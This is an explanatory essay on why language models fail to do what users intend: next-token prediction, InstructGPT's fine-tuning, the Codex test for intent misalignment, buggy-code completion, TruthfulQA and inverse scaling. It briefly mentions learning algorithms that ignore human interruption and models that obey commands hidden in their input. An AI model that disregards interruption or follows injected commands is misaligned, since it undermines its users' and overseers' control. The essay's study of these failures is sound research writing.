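# Why language models fail to act in line with human intent, and how vision-language models built on them inherit the failure

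## Intent, next-word prediction and the meaning of misalignment

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models that have gone through considerable further training. Researchers call a language model misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its user wants, and the most telling cases are those in which the model could have done what the user wanted. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Developers usually build one on an existing language model, so it may inherit that model's faults.

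The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the abilities of current AI systems as "jagged": they do very well on difficult benchmarks, fail at some basic tasks, and still sometimes give false information. When a system that can answer graduate-level science questions gets something simple wrong, the error alone doesn't show whether the system lacked the ability or had it and produced something else.

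### From predicted text to an assistant

Before a language model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between the units are numbers that training adjusts. The first and longest phase is pretraining. Developers feed the network text from books, web pages and code, hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens of it by the account in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training algorithm then nudges the numbers so that the token which really did come next would have received a higher probability. This is next-token prediction. For a text of tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, pretraining lowers the sum

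$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7 (in natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the text was true, or whether it would be of use to anybody.

Pretraining produces a base model. A person uses it by supplying a prompt, which is the opening of a text. Software picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and repeats. The prompt has no separate place for requests, so the model continues a request like any other text. If the prompt is "Write a story about a wise frog", the model will continue it with something that tends to follow such words in its training text, which might be a story or the next exercise on a creative-writing worksheet.

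Turning a base model into an assistant takes more training, called post-training. It commonly starts with instruction tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a much smaller body of text made up of instructions, each with a good response. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) instruction-tuned OpenAI's base model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors to write responses to roughly 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors had to make up others because people seldom sent instruction-like prompts to the ordinary GPT-3.

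Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. It relies on people judging responses, which is often easier than writing good ones. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which of them a person would prefer. The language model then produces responses to more prompts, and training shifts it towards those that the reward model scores highly. The contractors in the GPT-3 project ranked between four and nine responses at a time, for some 33,000 prompts. The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

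### What counts as the user's intent

Ouyang and colleagues divide a user's intentions into explicit and implicit ones. The explicit intention is the instruction, and the implicit intentions are expectations people rarely state, such as that the response should be truthful and not biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. For example, someone who asks for a list of five museums in Lyon specifies a number and a format. They don't say that the museums have to exist, but they plainly don't want a list with two invented ones.

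A prompt can also imply an intention without containing an instruction. Two short frog stories followed by a blank suggest that the user wants a third, and the first paragraph of a story suggests that the user wants the rest. The contractors had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and they skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. The study therefore measures a third party's reading of the intention, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what the user meant. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for such judgements, but people working from the same guidelines still often disagreed about what the user wanted.

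The criteria can also conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something harmful. During training the project prioritized helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluations it asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. Honesty was hard to measure because that would require comparing a model's output with what the model "believes", which no one could determine from the network. The project therefore measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements are correct. A false output is not necessarily dishonest, since the model may contain no representation of the truth.

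A larger question is whose wishes should count. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) lists candidates including an individual, a company, a country and all of humanity. It points out that even for one person, the target could be the literal instruction, the preferences revealed by the person's choices, or the person's well-being. Most of the evidence about language models concerns the easiest case, one user with one request, where these moral questions are mostly secondary.

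### A test that leaves the model's intentions out

Kenton and colleagues distinguish intent alignment, in which a system tries to do what the user wants, from behaviour alignment, which requires only that the system act as a human wants. An intent-aligned system could still make mistakes. Intent alignment is hard to assess because nobody knows how to express "trying" mathematically for an AI system, and it is unclear whether current systems have intentions at all. Asking the system wouldn't settle the matter, because its answer may not be trustworthy.

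Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran into the same difficulty with Codex, a GPT model that they had trained further on public code from GitHub. They wanted something that an experiment could check. Under their test, a model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and two conditions hold:

- the model is capable of outputting A;
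- the model is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

The key word is "capable", which covers latent abilities as well as visible ones. Chen and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for it. First, a model is capable of a task if some technique gets it to do the task without adding a new ability. The technique could be a better prompt, a little extra training on far less data than pretraining used, or a direct change to the network's internals. Second, a model is capable of a task if it can do another task that requires it. By this reasoning, a model that reliably adds three-digit numbers must be able to add single digits, even if it makes mistakes when asked for a single-digit sum directly.

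The test depends only on what the user prefers and what the model outputs under conditions an experimenter can set up. It requires no assumption about the model's aims, so researchers can use it even if they disagree about the model's inner life.

This definition of misalignment has weak points, and Chen and colleagues say they don't intend it to be final. The condition about related tasks depends on an assumption about how the network works internally. A model might get three-digit sums right without ever using single-digit addition, and we couldn't tell from its outputs. The second condition of the main test is also hard to establish. Codex's developers assumed that a small amount of training would teach the model to detect a request for correct code, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

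Users also want several things at once, which makes misalignment harder to identify. A model that writes a long answer for someone who likes brevity may be giving up brevity for completeness, which the same person also likes. One can't call that misaligned without knowing that the model could have satisfied the person's preferences better overall. This is mostly not a problem with buggy code, because hardly anyone would accept a bug in exchange for something else, but it is a bigger problem with tone or length.

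### Three failures that look alike

The test is most useful for sorting failures that look the same to a user, such as the following cases, which all produce a bad output.

A model can fail because it lacks an ability. Chen and colleagues gave Codex a description of a function that takes four numbers, x, y, z and w, adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex wrote code that changed x and y correctly but left w unchanged and returned only z times w. With x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the right answer is 16, but the Codex function returns 12. When the researchers chained simple operations together in a description, each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. In their terms, a model that fails this way is incompetent, not misaligned. That verdict is provisional, because the sufficient conditions can establish that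 a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and a different prompt might still work.

Unusual input produces a different kind of failure. Kenton and colleagues report a 2020 test in which Lacker asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously. GPT-3 answered as confidently as it would a sensible question, with a circular sentence about "the ideas of a sleep furiously". Such questions are presumably rare in its training text, and a model can lose abilities it shows elsewhere when a prompt is far from anything in training. Sabeti then added a few sample replies to nonsense questions to the prompt, and GPT-3 dealt properly with this question and some others, but still gave nonsense answers to many more. Where the better prompt worked, GPT-3 was capable of the better reply by the standard of the Codex test, so its original failure starts to look like misalignment.

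As an example of the remaining kind, suppose a programmer's file already contains a function with an off-by-one error, so that it skips the last item of a list. She asks a model for a second, unrelated function. The model writes it with a new bug, although it writes the same function correctly when the code above the request is clean. She wants working code both times, and the model's success with the clean file shows that it can write it. If a little training would also let the model tell a request for working code from a request for buggy code, both conditions hold. Unusual input is a poor explanation for the new bug, because public code is full of small errors like the one in her file. Codex behaved much like this in an experiment by Chen and colleagues.

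### Where the gap comes from

A test of this kind can detect misalignment without explaining it. Kenton and colleagues consider the designer's role. They use "specification" for everything the designer supplies, including the data, the training objective and the learning algorithm. Misspecification is a gap between what the designer meant and what the designer implemented.

The gap can come from the data. Web text contains biases and factual errors, and a model trained to predict that text learns to predict them too. The developers of GPT-3 filtered their web data by its similarity to a curated collection, but that collection also shows signs of bias. The gap can also come from the training process, whatever the data contain. Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and a human may sometimes interrupt it. Of two standard algorithms,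 Q-learning converges on behaviour that ignores the possibility of interruption, but SARSA does not. A designer who wants interruptions ignored and picks SARSA has therefore specified the wrong training process. Finally, the gap may appear only in use, when the system meets situations the designer never considered. Kenton and colleagues place the question about colourless green ideas in this third category.

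Kenton and colleagues count a model that fails on unusual input as misspecified, while Chen and colleagues call this a robustness failure and place it outside misalignment. The accounts also differ in that Kenton and colleagues define misspecification as a designer's mistake, a word that seems a little strong for pretraining. Developers know that predicting web text doesn't match what they want from a model, but they use it because collecting and checking a corpus of that size themselves would be very expensive. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, call the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely.

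### Two meanings of "alignment"

Papers on vision-language models use the word "alignment" for two different things, sometimes within a page. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) uses it for how well a vision model's internal representation of a picture corresponds to a language model's representation of the caption. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) uses it for making a model's outputs match what people prefer, and *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) likewise treats instruction tuning and RLHF as ways of improving alignment. *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (2024) uses the first sense in its title and refers to "preference alignment" in its text.

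Researchers mix the two meanings of "alignment" partly because many think the two problems are causally linked. *SHAPE* (2025), for example, attributes the difficulty of matching outputs to human preferences mainly to the separate training of the vision and language parts. But such a causal claim can only be tested if the two problems have different names. From here on, "alignment" and "misalignment" refer only to behaviour and intent, and "modality alignment" refers to the matching of image and text representations.

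Modality alignment and alignment with the user's intent can fail independently. Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a red bus and asks for its colour in one word. If the model represents the bus well but replies with a paragraph on public transport, its modality alignment is good. It is still misaligned if it could have given the one-word answer and could detect that the user wanted it. Now suppose the photograph shows eleven birds, and the model gives the wrong count because the number was lost between the image and the language model. If no prompt or light retraining could recover the right count, this is a failure of modality alignment but not misalignment by the Codex test.

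## Evidence that pretrained models do not do what users ask

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3 by instruction tuning and RLHF. OpenAI gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." InstructGPT's output was an explanation that people went to the moon and sent back pictures so that everyone could see it. GPT-3's output was four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

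That continuation makes sense if the prompt is one line in a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, similarly explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were text on a random web page.

Ouyang and colleagues report similar cases. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more story requests. When they asked what a certain list does in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one. It did answer the code question in about half of all attempts, so it was able to do what they asked. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it is.

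### The InstructGPT evaluation

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT on ordinary requests, using models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The project's contractors chose between outputs, rated the quality of each from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it attempted the right task.

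At the largest size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the user's request, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT's output in 71 ± 4% of comparisons. They also preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

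The contractors' answers to the yes-or-no questions give some idea of what they were responding to. InstructGPT attempted the correct instruction more often than GPT-3 did, and it more often obeyed explicit constraints such as a two-paragraph limit. On closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's (17% according to OpenAI's post).

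The results on toxicity and bias were weaker. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT generated about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When instructed to produce biased output, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. At the largest size, an automatic scorer gave it an average toxicity of 0.40, against 0.29 for GPT-3. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. This pattern looks more like better instruction-following than a general reduction in toxicity, because InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when instructed to be respectful.

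### What the comparison isolates

At any given size, GPT-3 and InstructGPT have the same architecture and pretraining, and differ only in InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human demonstrations and rankings. Comparing them at 175 billion parameters therefore isolates the effect of that fine-tuning. Comparing them across sizes shows that, at least in this family of models, a hundredfold increase in parameters didn't make up for the lack of fine-tuning.

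It is harder to say whether the fine-tuning taught new abilities or brought out existing ones. OpenAI favours the second explanation and says the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The main argument for this is that fine-tuning took far less computation than pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a quadrillion operations a second). Instruction tuning took 4.9 and the RLHF model 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. That seems too little to teach a model French or the basics of astronomy, though it might well teach something narrower.

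The few-shot result is better evidence, because a prompt doesn't change the network. With the prompt, GPT-3 went from losing 85% of comparisons to losing 71%, about two fifths of the way to an even split. By the standard of the Codex test, the model was already capable of whatever a better prompt brings out. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and the team kept the one that the reward model scored highest, so a longer search might have closed more of the gap.

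The content of the fine-tuning data matters as well. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of instruction tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. These models did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and they lost to InstructGPT in 78% and 79% of comparisons. The public collections lean towards tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, so a model can be trained on many instructions but few of the kind its users give.

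### How far to trust the ratings

A contractor may prefer an output because it is correct or because it is polite and reads like an answer, and a preference rating doesn't separate the two. The yes-or-no questions help because whether an output invents facts or ignores a length limit isn't a matter of taste. But the same contractors answered them using OpenAI's guidelines, so their answers are not a fully independent check.

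The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one judge. Their disagreement can't explain the 85% win rate, though, because random disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50%. A taste that all the contractors shared could explain it, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which rules out the possibility that InstructGPT had merely learned the habits of its own trainers. But the second group came from the same vendors, and people hired for this kind of work may have similar tastes.

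The prompts could also have been unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written them for early InstructGPT models. But the results did not change significantly when the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts written for GPT-3 itself. Overall, the finding that GPT-3 fell well short of what users wanted looks solid, though it is less certain how much of the shortfall was in the substance of its answers.

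### Base and tuned models in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3 is old, and comparable human evaluations of recent base models are hard to find. Most of the newer evidence comes from automatically scored tests on open model families, whose developers publish both the base and tuned models.

The most direct evidence comes from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports scores of 49.0% for the base model Qwen2.5-14B and 51.1% for the base model InternLM2.5-20B. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports 83.0% and 87.1% for tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. These scores suggest a gap of more than 30 points, even though the tuned models are smaller. The estimate is rough because it compares different models, and the two tuned ones had received extra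 training in following instructions.

As with FLAN and T0, the wrong kind of fine-tuning doesn't help models follow instructions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 40 steps of training on worked maths solutions raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on a maths test from 65.7% to 73.6% but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 49.0% to 35.4%.

The results are very different for problem-solving ability. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. Each model had 20 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. The table shows some of the results on Math-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

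| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 29.0% | 67.2% |
| SmolLM 3B | 72.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.8% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8% | 95.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Tuning added 38 points for Llama 3 3B and less than one point for Kimi K2, the largest model in the table. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the three largest base models beat their tuned versions by one to four points when the prompt included eight worked examples.

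The base models may have had an advantage in these results because they used a different sampling method, which starts each attempt from a different likely first token. Using another grading program also shrank the Qwen3 base model's lead from 10.8 points to 0.8. On a test of clinical calculations, two unrelated base models have almost identical scores in every category, which looks like a mistake, so the claim that base models win there too should be set aside. The models also got twenty attempts, while a user normally sees one answer. Twenty attempts can still show whether a base model has an ability at all, and large base models can clearly solve school and competition maths problems.

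Smaller comparisons give mixed results. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested pairs of base and tuned models from several families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, on their knowledge of real-world statistical distributions. The tuned model did at least as well as the base model in every pair, but all the models did poorly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared base and tuned Qwen3 models on two small grammar tasks. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", and the tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" to fit a number that came later in the sentence. The base models could work out the number and produced it correctly even after the wrong verb.

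The size of the gap today depends on the task. For large models, it is a few points in either direction on maths problems and probably around 30 points on obeying stated constraints. Researchers still account for the second gap when they design experiments. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives base models three worked examples before each question, on the grounds that they don't reliably follow an instruction alone. Without the examples, researchers couldn't tell whether a model had failed at the task or misunderstood the format.

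### Assistant-style text in pretraining

A score of about 50% on IFEval is still surprisingly high for a model with no post-training. The score is this high partly because recent pretraining corpora contain a lot of text that looks like an assistant answering a user.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave base models 500 maths questions with no surrounding text and had another model judge whether each output answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which Liu and colleagues call "a nearly pure base model", answered least often. The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often when the researchers put the question inside a template, a fixed text that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant.

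The same template lowered Qwen2.5's scores. With no change to the network, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five maths benchmarks when it saw only the question, 23.8% with four worked examples, and 0.0% with the template. Its developers had included question-and-answer data from a chat model in its pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this data joined questions directly to their answers. If so, a question alone looks like the start of a training document, and the model continues it with an answer. They could not inspect the training corpus to test this hypothesis, but it fits the results well.

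Other researchers put such text into the corpus on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes using an instruction-tuned Mistral model to rewrite web pages as conversational questions and answers, so the output of a post-trained model becomes pretraining data for the next one. *FineInstructions* (2026) fills in about 18 million instruction templates, derived from real user queries, with material from web documents to produce billions of instruction-answer pairs. Models trained only on these pairs gave better free-form responses than models trained the standard way on the same number of tokens.

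*It's All Training* (2026) provides the most direct test, comparing three 600-million-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining data. One was trained on a synthetic corpus that included instructions and answer formats, one on English Wikipedia, and one on educational PDFs. Without post-training, neither the Wikipedia model nor the PDF model produced valid answers to multiple-choice questions. After a short round of post-training, those two still trailed the synthetic-data model by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, so the synthetic corpus did more than teach its model to answer questions. These models are very small, and encyclopedia articles and PDFs presumably contain less dialogue than a general web crawl, which includes forums and advice columns.

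Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) provide a looser comparison in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. They pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of filtered web pages and then instruction-tuned it. It averaged 31.3% on IFEval, while the untuned Qwen2.5-14B scored 49.0%. The Qwen model is more than three times larger, so differences in pretraining data can't explain the whole gap.

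All this makes "base model" a less precise label than it was in 2022. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), OpenAI's davinci-002 was the last model in its comparison whose training data didn't include text from earlier language models. Comparing a recent base model with its tuned version probably understates the gap between predicting text and doing what a user asks, because some of the tuning has in effect already happened during pretraining.

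## Training to imitate text, including text the user does not want

GPT-3's four extra requests after the moon-landing prompt may have been a good prediction of the text that would come next, even though they were a poor response to the user. A little algebra shows that pretraining rewards a model only for matching the text that usually follows a prompt.

### What the pretraining loss rewards

Take a single context, meaning the text so far. Let $d(x)$ be the share of cases in the training data where token $x$ comes next, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to $x$. Each time $x$ turns up, the model incurs a loss of $-\log p(x)$. Its average loss in this context splits into two parts:

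$$-\sum_x d(x)\log p(x) \;=\; -\sum_x d(x)\log d(x) \;+\; \sum_x d(x)\log\frac{d(x)}{p(x)}$$

The two sides are equal because $\log\frac{d(x)}{p(x)}$ is $\log d(x) - \log p(x)$, so the $\log d(x)$ terms on the right cancel. The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. It doesn't contain $p$, so training can't change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $p(x) = d(x)$ for every token. The same holds when we average over all contexts. A perfectly trained model therefore gives each continuation the probability it has in the training text, whether or not anybody wants it.

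For example, suppose that in some corpus another question follows a question 70% of the time, as on an exam paper, and an answer follows 30% of the time. For simplicity, each continuation is a single token. The table compares three possible models, using natural logarithms.

| Probability of another question | Probability of an answer | Entropy | KL divergence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
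| 70% | 30% | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.61 | 1.50 | 2.11 |

A user who asks questions would want the model in the last row, which has by far the highest loss. Training would push a model towards the one in the first row, which answers in three attempts out of ten, or never if the software always picks the most probable continuation.

However, $d$ depends on everything in the prompt. If the word "Answer:" comes after the question, an answer might follow 99% of the time, and the same perfectly trained model will then nearly always give one. This is presumably part of why worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-3.

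The algebra also has limits. Real models never reduce the KL divergence to zero. The loss is an average over contexts that occur in training, so we can infer very little from it about how a model will respond to a prompt unlike anything in the corpus. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models imitate unwanted text in response to real prompts.

### Completing code after bugs

Chen and colleagues tested this on Codex with HumanEval, their collection of short programming problems. Each problem has a description of a function and tests that check whether the code works. The researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 of the problems. They then ran Codex models of various sizes on 158 problems, presenting each one after three other problems with correct solutions, after three with buggy solutions, and with no solved problems before it. Some prompts also included an instruction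 to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction helped only a little. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger models still produced more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy solutions.

We would expect this from the loss. Buggy code probably tends to sit near other buggy code, so a model that predicts well should assign bugs a higher probability when the preceding code is buggy. The growth of the gap is weaker evidence than its existence, though. A small model solves few problems to begin with, so its score can't fall far, and a gap in percentage points would tend to grow with ability anyway.

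The model may have done worse on the buggy prompts just because they were so unusual, which would make this a failure of robustness and not misalignment. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because they chose bugs that they expected to be common on GitHub, in code that often runs without errors but gives a wrong result. Their argument seems convincing for each bug separately but less so for the whole prompt, since three tidy exercises in a row, each with a careful description and a subtly wrong solution, must be fairly rare on GitHub. Testing the model on equally odd prompts without bugs would help to separate the two explanations.

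Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, had models finish functions that already contained a potential bug. For one benchmark, they took correct solutions to HumanEval problems and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus. They then gave the model the code up to some point after the change and had it write the rest. They tested four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters. The models' pass@1, which is the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests, ranged from 41.1% to 54.9% after the unaltered code and from 0.5% to 3.1% after the altered code. When the models got only the description and had to write the whole function, they scored 3.9% to 9.3%, which was better than when they continued the altered code. On a second benchmark, made from rejected submissions to programming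 contests, pass@1 fell from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%.

These large drops reflect the difficulty of the task as well as misalignment, because the bug stays in the program and the model has to work around it. For example, one function is meant to detect when a bank balance falls below zero, but the altered line subtracts deposits instead of adding them. A clever continuation could compensate for that, but for some problems a good continuation may be very hard to find or may not exist. When a second model first rewrote the line most likely to contain the bug, the best of the four models improved its pass@1 from 3.1% to 24.9%. The same procedure lowered its pass@1 by about five percentage points when the code had no bug.

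The failure also differs from the one in Codex, which wrote worse code because of earlier bugs. When Dinh and colleagues inspected failed outputs from their best model, they found that in 90% of instances it didn't react to the bug, and its common completions were the same as for the correct code.

Next-token prediction can account for both results. Three buggy solutions are good evidence that a fourth will have bugs, while one flipped sign hardly changes what code usually comes next. But the explanation is too flexible, because almost any output can pass for "what usually follows" unless someone measures $d$. A better test would be to predict which wrong output a model will give.

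### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) comes closer to such a test. It is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. In the paper's terms, a model's false answer is an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the training distribution. GPT-3 also gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. People don't commonly write that, so the error is a failure to learn multiplication rather than an imitative falsehood. Better prediction should make such errors less common and imitative falsehoods more common.

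Lin and colleagues found that larger language models can be less truthful than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, the largest was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best performer, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

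The 58% figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions, because the researchers selected the questions to be hard for GPT-3. They tested candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437, and then used this experience to write another 380. The decline in truthfulness with model size is more informative, because it also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which the researchers hadn't used to select questions. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia or common sense, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Strange wording therefore can't explain most of the false answers.

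A more awkward problem is that the benchmark counts "No comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, so small models could score well without giving useful information. Larger models did give more informative answers. But they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question. On that version, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J model was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter one. Together, the two results make a fairly good case for imitation as the cause, at least in models of that period.

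It is less clear that GPT-3 was capable of giving the answers the user was looking for. The choice of prompt changed how often it was truthful, but didn't significantly change how often its answers were both true and informative. With the best prompt, 21% of its answers were both, against 87% of the person's. The prompt for truthfulness apparently led GPT-3 to make fewer false claims, but not to give more correct answers. By the Codex test, this shows only that GPT-3 was capable of avoiding a falsehood.

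### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models get larger or train for longer. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find more examples. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11 tasks, which they tested on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. None of the tasks met the criteria for the larger prizes, and many didn't sufficiently show that failure would matter in the real world. But people find most of the tasks easy, and the trends held across most of the model families.

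McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes. The table gives a shortened example of each.

| Suggested cause | Example | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the prompt | Write a quote that ends in "heavy": "Absence makes the heart grow..." | heavy | fonder |
| The model imitates unwanted patterns | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | yes | no |
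| The model does an easier task instead | A beagle is not a type of...: dog or pigeon? | pigeon | dog |
| Correct examples in the prompt mislead | After ten bets in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, David takes a bad bet and wins. Was he right to take it? | no | yes |

Only one of the four causes is labelled as imitation, but repeating a memorized quote follows just as directly from the training loss. After "Absence makes the heart grow", the next word in ordinary text is almost always "fonder". An instruction to end the quote differently has to outweigh that very strong expectation, and an image sometimes has to do the same in a vision-language model.

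These causes are hypotheses that fit the tasks and trends, but no experiment isolated them. The evidence from the task about John's pet is particularly weak. People often get this kind of inference wrong, so a model could have learned the fallacy from human text. But the right answer to every question in that task was "yes", and most models scored close to 100% or close to 0%. A larger model that tended to answer "no" to such prompts would produce the same results without having learned the fallacy.

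Several of the trends reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling: using a redefined symbol, breaking a repeating pattern, picking out the fact that would help to answer a question, and ignoring a command hidden in the input. On six tasks performance fell and then rose again as the models grew, and on the remaining one it rose throughout. When the prompt included one worked example, the trends on the four tasks that had shown inverse scaling also became flat or U-shaped.

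Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that a medium-sized model fails because it does an easier, similar task instead of the real one, while a large model can tell the two apart. This fits the beagle question well, since a model that can't follow the format will guess, and one that follows the format but misses the "not" will choose "dog" every time.

But a U-shape doesn't mean that a model has solved the task. McKenzie and colleagues note that the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on the beagle task and the altered quotes. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was close to perfect on the inference about John's pet and fully correct on the bets. It still scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model, on the altered quotes, a failure that is among those that follow most directly from the loss.

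Wei and colleagues also cite earlier evidence of a U-shape on TruthfulQA, and McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which RLHF reversed the trend towards repeating misconceptions. The newest model in any of these comparisons is GPT-4, so they don't measure how current models perform. The leading models of 2026 have had far more post-training, and many of these prompts are probably easy for them.

### Changing what the model imitates

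These studies all examined finished models and found outputs that resembled unwanted text. A more direct test of the cause is to change how the model learns from that text. Chen and colleagues had suggested labelling the pretraining data by quality and asking the model for text with the "high quality" label. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tried this for three properties: toxicity, personal information, and compliance with a Python style guide.

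A classifier scored every sentence in the training data for toxicity. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its score, pretrained a model on the marked text, and began the prompt with the "good" marker when they used the model. They call this conditional training. On the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, the outputs of an ordinary model had an average toxicity of 0.0141, and those of the conditionally trained model had an average of 0.0011. Both models had the same architecture and learned from the same documents, including the toxic sentences, so the reduction of about 92% has to come from the change in pretraining.

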